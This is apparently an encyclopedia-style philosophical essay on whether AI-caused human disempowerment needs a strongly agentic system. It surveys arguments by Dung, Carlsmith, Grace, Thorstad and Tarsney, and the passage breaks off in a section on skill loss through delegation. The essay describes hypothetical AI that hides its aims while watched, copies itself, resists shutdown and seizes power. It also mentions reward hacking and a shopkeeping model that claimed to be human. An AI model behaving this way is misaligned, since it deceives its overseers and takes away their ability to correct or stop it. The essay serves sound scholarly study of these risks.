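# Whether human disempowerment by AI requires any single strongly agentic system

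## The disempowerment argument and the place of agency in it

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible future in which, because of AI systems, humanity permanently loses the ability to determine what happens to it. Extinction would be one form of this. Much of the philosophical writing on the subject concerns scenarios in which a very capable AI system with its own aims comes into conflict with people and wins. Some authors think humanity could lose control even if no such system existed.

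Two stories describe how people could lose control of a country's electricity supply to AI. In the familiar one, the company that runs the grid installs a powerful AI system to manage it. Training has given the system an aim its designers didn't intend. It behaves well while engineers watch, copies itself to other computers, and eventually uses its control of the supply to stop anyone from switching it off. In the other story, no system schemes. The company hands load balancing to one program and pricing to another, and banks, courts and ministries do the same with their own decisions, each time because the software is cheaper or better. Thirty years later, nobody knows how to run the grid or much else by hand, and a vote to take the decisions back would change nothing.

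The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quotes Kulveit and co-authors (2025) on a loss of human influence "without any coordinated power-seeking". Whether disempowerment requires a scheming system depends on what the standard argument assumes about agency (roughly, the capacity to pursue goals), but the argument includes little discussion of it.

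### The five premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, put the takeover story into deductive form so that critics could point to the step they reject. Slightly shortened, the premises are:

1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
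3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned AI with the same capability.
4. If someone builds misaligned AI with that capability, someone will build misaligned AI that has the capability and also tries to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If someone builds an AI that meets all these conditions by 2100, it will have succeeded by 2100.

It follows that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument depends heavily on its definitions. Disempowerment is any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. Dung illustrates the forms short of extinction with chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on human decisions they cannot influence. An AI is "capable" of disempowering humanity if an attempt would succeed. A fair chance of success would not be enough. In this sense, Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating an ordinary player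 at chess even on a day when he chooses to lose. An AI is "misaligned" if it is not trying to do what its designers want it to do.

AI systems that surpass people in only a few fields that confer power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion, might be enough for premise 1, because software runs fast, never tires, and copies easily. Whoever can afford to train a large model can probably afford to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Dung inferred from language models' steady gains with more data and computing power that such systems are within reach. His examples stop at GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so more evidence supports the premise now than when he wrote.

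For premise 2, he cites commercial and military incentives. He also argues that as techniques leak and computing gets cheaper, many groups will be able to build what only one could build before. He doubts that the control of nuclear weapons is much reassurance about AI, because nuclear weapons need large, visible projects, contribute nothing to economic growth, and are widely feared.

Premise 3 rests on the difficulty of alignment. Designers have to specify the right goal and then get the system to keep to it in situations that training never covered. The review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a small failure of specification, in which developers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game and it steered in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. If many groups can build dangerous AI, every one of them has to align its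 system correctly. Premise 5 is close to a tautology, given what "capable" means, and only its date could be wrong.

Dung invites readers to assign a probability to each premise. Someone who gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, and gives premises 2, 3 and 4 the same probability assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The conclusion is at least that likely, because humanity might also lose control in a way the argument leaves out. Estimates vary widely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used a similar six-step argument covering the period up to 2070 and estimated about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later.

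### Instrumental convergence

Premise 4 has to get from a system that could disempower humanity to one that tries to, and misalignment alone is not enough for that. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs a power grid. Its designers wanted towns A and B both to get electricity, but in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. The system is misaligned and may do real harm, but it doesn't threaten the human future.

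The instrumental convergence thesis, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supplies the missing step in the argument. It holds that some aims, such as gaining power, are useful for a wide range of final goals, which are goals a system pursues for their own sake. The stock example is an AI whose final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. Money, factories and computers would let it make more paperclips. It would make fewer if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. People are the ones likely to switch it off, and they also want the metal for other things, so taking control away from them would produce more paperclips. The AI need not hate people, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal that more resources would serve.

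The argument then moves from what would be useful to an AI to what it will do. Dung argues that a system that optimises for its final goal will pursue an intermediate aim if it believes that it can achieve the aim and that doing so would help, and expects to sacrifice comparatively little. One can write this condition as *pV* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success as the system sees it, *V* is the gain by the standard of its final goal, and *C* is the sacrifice by the same standard. An AI that is capable in Dung's sense would succeed if it tried, so if it knows how capable it is, *p* is close to 1. The condition then depends on whether control over the world is worth more to the AI than the effort of taking it, and for a paperclip maximiser it plainly is.

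Some experimental evidence supports this. Carlsmith describes a simulated game of hide and seek in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to move and lock the blocks and ramps in the arena, because the team that controlled those objects tended to win. So AI systems can learn to compete for resources even when they are not directly rewarded for controlling them. But Carlsmith is unsure how much planning the players did, and the trainers did nothing to discourage this behavior, so the experiment provides little evidence about a system whose developers have trained it hard not to seize resources.

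Critics have challenged both individual parts of the thesis and the thesis as a whole. Bales and colleagues report the argument that self-improvement may not be a convergent aim, since an AI that cannot control what its improved successor will want has a reason to stay as it is. They also point out that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have. Human intentions and training methods will constrain those goals, so what is true of most possible goals may not be true of them.

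People are a further difficulty for the argument, because power would help most of them too, yet few try to subjugate everyone else. Dung grants that humans have many drives, some of which hold others back, but he thinks reinforcement learning (training by reward) tends to produce cleaner optimisers. He cites "reward hacking", behaviour like that of the circling boat, as a sign of this. He was more guarded when replying to a critic on an online forum, where he said that such training need not produce a clean structure of goals, and that the outcome "seems hard to predict" if one stops assuming a unified agent with no concern at all for others. This is a considerable concession, because Premise 4 predicts an attempt, and an incentive does not guarantee one if other dispositions can outweigh it.

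### Where agency enters

Dung's five premises do not include the claim that AI will be an agent, but their wording implies it, most clearly through the word "tries" in premise 4. The argument therefore does not cover harm caused without trying, as when an avalanche buries a village.

Agency also comes in through the word "capable". The definition depends on what would happen if the system tried to disempower humanity, and this has no clear answer for a system that cannot try to do anything. A set of lending, hiring and billing programs might together leave people with no say over their lives, yet none of the programs would be capable of disempowering humanity in Dung's sense. "Misaligned" also assumes that the system has goals, since Dung clearly means systems that pursue the wrong ones. Read literally, though, the definition also covers a pocket calculator, which doesn't try to do anything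 and so doesn't try to do what its designers want.

The largest assumption is that the system optimises for final goals. If it doesn't, the usefulness of power gives no reason to expect the system to seek it. More computing power would help Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, win more games, but AlphaGo has never tried to acquire any. Carlsmith notes that its model of the world covers only the Go board.

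Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that tries to do without the words "agent" and "goal". If a system brings about outcomes of a certain type in many complex circumstances, and we expect it to do the same in a new circumstance where gaining power would promote such outcomes, then we should expect it to gain power there. This version depends heavily on the expectation that old behaviour will carry over. If training rewarded the outcomes but penalised every visible grab for power, it is unclear what will carry over. Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger with something like planning in it. He also warns that in his own reasoning it is possible to "conflate weaker vs. stronger concepts at different points".

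Dung responds in a footnote to the objection that current AI systems are not agents. He argues that they differ from full agents only in degree, and that reward hacking, which already occurs, could plausibly lead to disempowerment in a powerful enough system. Sufficient agency might also arise as a by-product of better long-term planning and reasoning, or because developers set out to build it. All of this may be right, and current systems may still be far from full agency, depending on what they have less of than full agents do.

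### Agency as a profile

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. The conditions that AI researchers set are much looser than those for human agency, according to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, includes anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, so a thermostat qualifies. Another requires actions that consistently serve goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

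In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes describing each system's agency by a profile on five dimensions rather than by a yes-or-no definition. A yes-or-no definition would help little here because the claim is about degrees of agency.

Goal-directedness is the basic one. A system has it in a minimal form if it seeks out certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them after a disturbance, so that describing it as having goals helps to predict what it does. It is more goal-directed if it works out the expected value of its options from their consequences than if it has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. Autonomy means starting one's own activity and, at higher levels, relying more on what one has learned than on what a designer built in. Efficacy, Dung's term for direct impact on the world, is the ability to change things without a human intermediary. Long-term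 planning begins when a system has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching only for what they make possible later. Acting for reasons is the most demanding. On Dung's account, a system certainly does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

A system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on every other dimension of agency. Those other dimensions can vary independently. One system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on at least one, so two systems may have no overall ranking. Dung considers minimal goal-directedness necessary for power-seeking to be dangerous, long-term planning probably necessary, and autonomy and direct impact important. Even a system that lacks autonomy and direct impact might do massive harm by deceiving the people who act on its output. He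 leaves open whether acting for reasons is relevant.

Carlsmith uses a single, narrower notion, "agentic planning", in which a system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. He prefers "planning" to "trying" because people also say that a microwave is trying to warm their food. The system's internal process need not resemble human thought, but it must be close enough to choosing actions for their modelled consequences that one can predict the system on that basis. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo qualify, but thermostats, forest fires and language models that merely write out a business plan on request do not. The objectives need not be long-term or constant, and a planner may consist of parts that do no planning themselves. To get from agentic planning to a bid for power, Carlsmith adds "strategic awareness", a model of the world good enough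 to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

### A thermostat, a pricing program and a shopkeeper

Three systems show how much profiles can differ. The first is an ordinary thermostat. The second is a program that sets prices for an online shop and has learned by trial and error which price brings the most profit over time in each set of market conditions.

The third exists. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with responsibility for stock, prices and staying solvent. Anthropic reports that the model lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss after employees goaded it. Progress since has been quick, and within about a year Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending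 machine* (2026) reported on AI-run stores and cafés. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes one of them, which opened in April 2026, as a test of AI with end-to-end responsibility for a business. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, the store's AI manager, Luna, wrote job advertisements, held interviews and hired two full-time staff.

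| | Thermostat | Pricing program | Shopkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline: holds a temperature, but a simple rule predicts it as well | Real, but habitual: it has learned which prices pay | Higher: weighs options by what they would lead to, unreliably |
| Autonomy | Switches itself on; learns nothing | Runs unprompted and learns within one task | Works for long stretches on an assigned job |
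| Direct impact | Physical but tiny | Changes prices without approval | Orders and sells; needs people for physical work |
| Long-term planning | None | Minimal: will give up profit now for more later | Links hiring, stock and prices over weeks |
| Acting for reasons | No | No | Disputed |
| Agentic planning | No | No: it has no model of the world to plan with | Yes, at least in part |

The entries are judgements, and some could be different. Direct impact is the least informative row. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scale from 0 to 5, on which a system with slight effects in the physical world scores 3, as does one with substantial effects that has to work through people. The thermostat and Luna could therefore get the same score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also observe that a single model's score changes with the tools and surroundings its users give it, so a profile describes a system in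 use more than the model inside it.

The pricing program and the shopkeeper are both weakly agentic. A weakly agentic system pushes towards an assigned result in familiar circumstances but does not pursue it by every effective means. The pricing program will never lobby a regulator, because it can only set prices. Anthropic's shopkeeper could do far more, but customers still talked it into giving up its profits. A strongly agentic system pursues its own long-range goals consistently, plans for them, and takes effective opportunities to advance them, including opportunities to gain power. A strongly agentic shopkeeper whose goal was to keep its shop open would notice that Anthropic could end the experiment and try to make that difficult.

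These labels have an older use. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) recall in *Active Inference* that the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings called an agent "weak" if it was autonomous, communicative, responsive and goal-directed, and "strong" if it also had human-like states such as belief, obligation and emotion. For disempowerment, what matters is how far a system will go for a goal and whose goal it is, so a machine with beliefs and emotions could still be weakly agentic in this sense.

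Premise 4 requires strong agency. An AI that tries to disempower humanity to make paperclips has to care about a distant result, stick to it through a long and risky plan, and treat human control as an obstacle to remove. A system that scores high on planning and direct impact would be more effective at this, but it would not necessarily have the consistency or the goal. The incentives behind premise 2 are to build systems that do useful work, and Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has objected that such work may require only weak agency.

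## The objection from two senses of agency, and the reply to it

Someone reads on a menu that a curry is hot and reasons that, since hot food burns the skin if it spills, the curry will too. Both premises sound true, but "hot" means spicy in the first and high in temperature in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. It is easy to miss when the two meanings usually go together, as they do with curry.

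Some critics think that "agent" misleads people about AI in the same way, because it can mean a weakly or a strongly agentic system. Their equivocation objection has four steps:

1. Market pressure gives us reason to expect AI agents in the weak sense.
2. Instrumental convergence gives us reason to expect a bid for power only from misaligned agents in the strong sense.
3. A system can be an agent in the weak sense without being one in the strong sense.
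4. So it does not follow that market pressure will produce AI that seeks power over people.

Using "agent" in only one sense doesn't repair the argument. Nobody has given a reason to think that agents in the weak sense seek power, or that the market will supply agents in the strong sense. A shop will pay for a program that finds profitable prices, for example, but it gains nothing if the program also tries to keep itself running after the shop closes.

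### Grace's pseudo-agents

The main source for the objection is Grace (2022), *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Grace was responding to her own outline of the case for existential risk, which she based on reading and many conversations with people who worry about AI. In her outline, superhuman AI systems will probably be "goal-directed", most of the goals they might have would be disastrous for people, and such systems could take control of the future. She lists three reasons to expect goal-directedness: it is commercially valuable, training may produce it by accident, and a system that has a little of it may make itself more consistent over time. She objects that these reasons may support one kind of goal-directedness while the danger comes from another.

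The dangerous kind of agency is clearest in a utility maximiser, a system that scores every outcome and always does whatever it believes will score highest. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but both projects need energy. If there isn't enough for both, each person has a reason to take it from the other.

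Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser. It tends to bring about some outcome in a range of circumstances, but one cannot infer that it will take any particular opportunity to do so. Every real system, including a person, is at best a pseudo-agent, because perfect maximisation needs more computation than any physical thing can carry out. The important difference between systems is how close they come to it. Grace's spectrum starts with a thermostat. A thermostat that also operates the windows intelligently is a little further along. A system near the far end keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire.

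"Weak pseudo-agents" are less like maximisers than people are. They make an outcome much more likely, but they don't look for new ways to reach it or alter themselves to pursue it more consistently. Grace's example is a house-tidying machine made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north if its body is in the hallway. With enough well-chosen rules, the house ends up tidy. Locking the family out would keep the house tidier, but the machine won't do it, because no process inside it is searching for ways to get a tidy house.

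Weak agents need not be this simple. Grace also describes a future in which some AI systems try to direct traffic, some try to win elections for the Democratic Party, and some try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. These systems forecast and make strategic plans, but they behave like people with those goals. A system working for Walmart, for example, would not develop nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because a person trying to make Walmart profitable wouldn't.

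Grace's commercial argument is that the most profitable level of agency is probably well short of the maximum. She reasons that goal-directedness is useful because the user can hand over an objective and leave the system to work out how to achieve it. A weak pseudo-agent provides much of this benefit. A maximiser would provide more, but it would also exploit every gap between what the user asked for and what the user wanted, and small failures of this kind would cost money long before a large one threatened the world. Her one piece of evidence, which she calls minor, is that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

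Short time horizons are another reason for doubt. A player who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend that time raising money for better training. Taking over the world takes a lot of time and resources, so it appeals mainly to a system that cares about the distant future, and firms seldom plan a hundred years ahead. Grace concedes that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

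### From Grace's outline to Dung's fourth premise

Grace was not writing about Dung, whose paper appeared two years after hers, so applying her point to his premise 4 extends it. His argument is valid, so any shift in meaning is in the reasons he gives for his premises. The incentives behind premise 2 are to build useful AI, while his case for premise 4 concerns systems that optimise for final goals. Both reasons apply to the same systems only if useful AI will be that sort of optimiser. The objection to Dung is therefore that premise 4 lacks support.

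Premise 4 is also less demanding than Grace's outline in one respect. In her outline, any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, while Dung needs only one system that can disempower humanity and tries to. Premise 4 could be true even if nearly all AI systems were weak pseudo-agents, as long as somebody built an exception. But that exception would have to be able to defeat everybody else, including their AI.

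### The same charge about "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) raised a similar objection to the use of the word "intelligence" a year before Grace, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The argument they examined has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, but at a higher level. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

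Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program. To think of bribing its opponent or guarding its power supply, the program has to consider what affects winning besides the moves on the board. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do this wouldn't also consider whether winning at Go is worth so much. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding which battles matter. An AI would seem to need to think like the general to take over the world, but it might then reconsider its goals.

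Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip maximiser can consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge that by the number of paperclips, because maximising them is still its goal. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. Häggström leaves some questions open in case objective moral truths exist that could move any sufficiently intelligent being. Unless such truths exist, this is a good answer, because a system can understand a moral consideration without caring about it.

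The answer works for intelligence because Häggström finds one sense of the word in which both premises are plausible. To do the same for agency, a defender of Dung would have to use the strong sense throughout and show that somebody will build strong agents, and Häggström's paper doesn't show this. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't give up its narrow goal for a worthier one, he answered that its goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips. That is true by the definition of a maximiser, but it doesn't show whether anyone will build one.

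If the equivocation objection succeeds, the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity loses its support, though it could still be true. Müller and Cannon end with a similar caution, allowing that there may be a good argument they haven't considered and that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people design or use it badly. Defenders of the conclusion can therefore try to show that strong agents are coming after all, or look for a way humans could lose control without such an agent.

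### Answers that keep the strong agent

One answer, suggested by Dung's footnote on agency, is that AI systems differ from full agents only in degree. Grace's own spectrum supports this answer. If nothing physical is a perfect maximiser, danger cannot depend on perfection, so the objection should not demand an ideal agent. Grace also remarks that humans, who may not be very far along the spectrum, already seem enough like maximisers to be alarming. But a difference of degree can still be large, and this answer leaves open where on the spectrum the danger begins and how far along it useful systems will be. Grace treats both as empirical questions.

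Another answer appeals to coherence. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. It would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. An intelligent system would notice such losses and remove the inconsistencies that cause them, and a system without such inconsistencies behaves like a utility maximiser. On this view, weakly agentic systems will become strongly agentic if they are intelligent enough.

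Grace accepts that some pressure of this kind exists, but she doubts that it reliably makes a system coherent. Suppose a system ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It detects that it treats oranges as better than pears in some comparisons and worse in others, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. It now ranks apples above bananas, bananas above oranges and pears, and pears above apples, so its preferences are still circular. She suspects that repairs usually do better than this one. A defender can add that a system able to redesign itself thousands of times would continue until it found nothing left to fix. This is plausible for a machine that already examines and rewrites its own thinking, but the house-tidying machine has no rule that would start the process. Even a perfectly coherent system might have goals that are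 easy to satisfy or that cover only the next few days.

The simplest answer is that people will make strong agents on purpose. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks it likely that we will choose to create increasingly agentic systems whether or not intelligence requires agency. He writes that a language model on its own isn't particularly agentic, but developers can place it inside a larger program that takes an objective from a user, has the model draw up a plan, carries the plan out and revises it as results come in. Such a system can do a worker's job, which could make it enormously valuable. This argument is convincing about planning and independence, but less so about the other half of strong agency, since the objective comes from the user and the system is valuable because it achieves what the user wants. A terrorist group or a careless researcher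 might want a machine that stops at nothing, but that isn't evidence of a market for one. Experimental evidence is needed to tell whether training gives such systems further goals that nobody asked for.

### How much instrumental convergence the argument needs

Suppose developers do build AI that plans for goals of its own. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for a bid for power still fails, and he names Dung's version among those he has in mind. He separates three claims that authors often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

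- *Goal Realization*: power and certain other things are useful for a wide range of final goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last of these supports the prediction of a takeover. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. In Dung's condition *pV* > *C*, those concerns make the sacrifice *C* very large, however certain he is of success. An agent can be fully coherent, plan decades ahead and still refuse to make that sacrifice, so premise 4 needs more than coherence and planning.

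Dung would answer that the AI is misaligned, but Thorstad points out that misalignment can be slight. A system that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but no threat. The argument works only if the system gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or values some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else. Thorstad doubts that training errors will be that large in systems trained on nearly all human writing. He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. This shows that a model can identify the unstated limits of an instruction, but it is weak evidence about conduct because, as Thorstad observes when he discusses deception,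 a system that aimed to disempower people would have good reason to give the same reply.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves between states with different rewards. If one move leads to more possible futures than another, then under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, it is at least as likely to be the best move. Being switched off is a state that leads only to itself, so most shufflings favour staying on.

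Thorstad replies that an agent can keep its options open without disempowering anyone, and that the theorem depends on how one counts the options. If the designers replaced the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, in which it did nothing but count sheep, the same reasoning would imply that most agents would choose to go there. If a sophisticated agent would not be fooled by this change, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. He also thinks that we can learn little about any real agent from the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap those two numbers on paper, but it doesn't follow that he avoided becoming a robber by luck.

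Tarsney is more favourable to the thesis. He asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew only that it had some final goals, and he assumes that it maximises expected utility, which is the average score of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He calls the set of results and probabilities that a course of action leads to a lottery, and he measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about. If situation A offers every lottery that situation B offers and some more, then A gives more power. A is never worse for the agent, because it can still pick whatever it would have picked in B, and for some goals one of the extra lotteries will be better than anything in B. An agent with randomly chosen goals is therefore more likely to choose A than B. If A extends B in every direction, so that the agent can improve on any lottery in B whatever its goals, it is practically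 certain to choose A.

Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and also predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Applied to ten possible outcomes, his proof compares two kinds of power. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets an agent raise the chance of any one outcome to a quarter, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in twelve.

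| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other nine | Certain to be satisfied | Satisfied with probability 11/12 |
| Agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the other nine | Satisfied with probability 1/9 | Satisfied with probability 1/4 |

The first agent prefers the power to rule something out, and the second prefers the power to favour something. We can't say which power an agent will seek unless we know which kind it is.

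Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is partly true, but that its usefulness for prediction depends on the setting. Near-absolute power would let an AI bring about almost any result it liked, so a good chance of gaining it would tempt most maximisers. An AI's behaviour is much harder to predict in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for that much power and seeking it is risky. He adds that gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who spoke up, each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when the parties want different things and won't defer.

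Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney's results concern agents with random goals, and he says he has not argued that real AI systems will have even roughly random goals. He also adopts as a working assumption the claim that optimisation must produce utility maximisers, though he is sceptical of it. So his results support Dung's argument only if developers build something close to a maximiser and fail to give it values that would restrain it.

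### The many-systems reply

The many-systems reply is that people could lose control even if useful AI is only weakly agentic. Firms and governments hand decisions to AI systems that are good at their assigned tasks, and competitors who refuse to do the same fall behind. As people stop taking part in these decisions, they lose the skills and leverage they would need to take them back. If this goes far enough and nobody can reverse it, the result meets Dung's definition of disempowerment.

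Grace herself has helped to set out arguments of this kind. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024), a wiki page of which she is the primary author, lists the familiar argument as "competent non-aligned agents" and others under separate headings. One is that AI will become so much better than people at making decisions that people will leave most decisions to it and so lose control of the future. Another is that events will move too fast for human choices to have much effect. A third is that competition can push a group into a result that none of its members wants. The page illustrates this third argument with a picture of rabbits in Australia, which caused a population crisis without planning to and kept breeding until the government stepped in.

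Each of these arguments has an obvious weakness, and the wiki page gives counterarguments. People already own software that makes many decisions far better than they do, and it has not generally disempowered them. They can also keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and make the systems compete for their business. Grace, Young and Hart (2024) point out in *Argument for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* that AI might improve the dynamics of competition. Arms races depend partly on uncertainty about who will win, so better information about who is ahead could slow them down. The many-systems reply has the advantage of not assuming that anyone will build a strong agent, but it still needs evidence that delegation will go further, and be harder to undo, than it has so far.

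An argument that leaves out agency also doesn't necessarily conclude that humans will be disempowered. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* argues for concern about AI without making claims about agency or goals. It starts from the fact that every powerful institution so far has needed people to run it. A court, for example, could not serve a summons if nobody came to work. AI may soon make it possible to build powerful systems that don't need people, and these will be easier to improve. But the danger the essay describes is that humans will gain power quickly, perhaps only temporarily, and that rapid gains in human power have increased existential risk in the past. That could be a good reason to worry about AI even if people never lost control to it.

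### One system or many, weak agency or strong

The word "single" is also ambiguous in the claim that disempowerment requires a single strongly agentic system. Someone who denies the claim might mean that several strong agents could together disempower humans, or that no strong agent is needed. Separating the number of systems from the strength of their agency gives four cases.

| | Weak agency | Strong agency |
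|---|---|---|
| One system | Everyone relies on the same program for so many decisions that nobody can manage without it | One AI with its own aims seizes control |
| Many systems | Separate programs in banks, courts and ministries together leave people without a say | Several AIs with rival aims compete for the resources that people need |

Both cases on the right assume what the objection denies. This is obvious when a single AI seizes control, but easier to overlook when there are many strong agents and no leader. The systems may even be enemies, and none of them has to want humanity disempowered. Each only has to want land, energy and computers more than it minds the consequences. This case answers the doubt that any one machine could overpower the whole world, but it doesn't answer the equivocation objection, because every system in it still pursues its own goals by gaining power. If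 we have no reason to expect the market to produce one such system, we also have no reason to expect it to produce a hundred. Bales, for example, mostly assumes that AI systems, in the plural, will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether disempowerment would follow. That is a fair question, but answering it doesn't give someone who doubts the assumption a reason to accept it.

Both cases on the left, including the one with a single system, answer the objection. A country that ran its hospitals, courts and power stations on one company's model could become helpless without it, even if the model had no goals. So the reply to the equivocation charge depends on the systems being weakly agentic, not on how many there are. Their number still matters, because it is hard to imagine every bank and ministry handing its decisions to one program, but easy to imagine each adopting its own,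 especially if its rivals already have.

### A test for routes without a strong agent

The earlier story of the electricity grid and its forgotten skills is consistent, which is enough to show that disempowerment does not logically require a strong agent. Crossing the Atlantic doesn't logically require an engine either, but nearly everyone who crosses it uses one. Strong agents might likewise be necessary in every case that has a realistic chance of happening. Weak systems might prove too unreliable to replace people, or people might always take back the decisions they had handed over unless a strong agent resisted. The logical claim is that disempowerment could happen even if no AI had goals beyond its assigned task. The practical claim is that disempowerment would be probable enough under that condition to worry about, and supporting it takes evidence about firms, governments and machines.

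This suggests testing any proposed route to disempowerment by asking whether the outcome would still follow if no AI had goals beyond its assigned task. Suppose a bank cannot take lending decisions back from its software. The route fails the test if this is because the software has hidden its records to avoid being replaced, but passes if it is because the last loan officer retired ten years ago and rivals would undercut the bank while it trained new ones. A route can pass even if strong agents exist, so long as the outcome doesn't depend on them.

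The test has a loophole, because a strong agent could pass as an obedient one. An AI assigned the task of maximising paperclips might conquer the world without having any goal beyond that task. A task can therefore count as assigned only if the system pursues it in the weak sense, without using every means that would work.

An analogy can fail the test even when the argument it illustrates passes. AI Impacts compares people surrounded by far more competent AI to Henry VI, who was crowned as a child and had official power but much less ability than his advisers. In its written argument, AI Impacts mentions only competence and the handing over of decisions. But a king's advisers have estates, families and ambitions of their own, which create much of the danger to a child king. To pass the test, a story about AI advisers would have to include a way for the king to lose his kingdom even though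 his advisers want nothing for themselves.

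## How delegation can erode people's ability to take decisions back

A bank gives its loan officers a program that predicts which small businesses will repay their loans. The program is right more often than the officers and answers in seconds. In the first year, they read every application and compare its prediction with their own. They nearly always agree with it, so they begin to read only the unusual applications, and later only the summaries. When officers retire, the bank doesn't replace them. After ten years, the board can still vote to return lending decisions to people, but no one at the bank has judged a business from its accounts for a long time.

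Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system while formally keeping the authority to take it back. At the bank, the program did the job better and more cheaply than the officers, so they handed it over. They then practised and checked less, which made taking the job back expensive. The board still had the authority to take it back after losing the ability to do so. The program had no goals of its own. It predicted repayments, and the bank lost that ability through its own choices about reading and hiring.

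So the story describes a way people could be disempowered without any single strongly agentic system. How likely it is depends on how quickly people lose skill and stop checking AI decisions, and on whether they can recover.

### Less practice

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied what participants had to pay to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. Participants asked more often when it cost less. Those who asked also did worse once the AI was gone, but they had chosen to ask, so some of them may have been slower learners to begin with.

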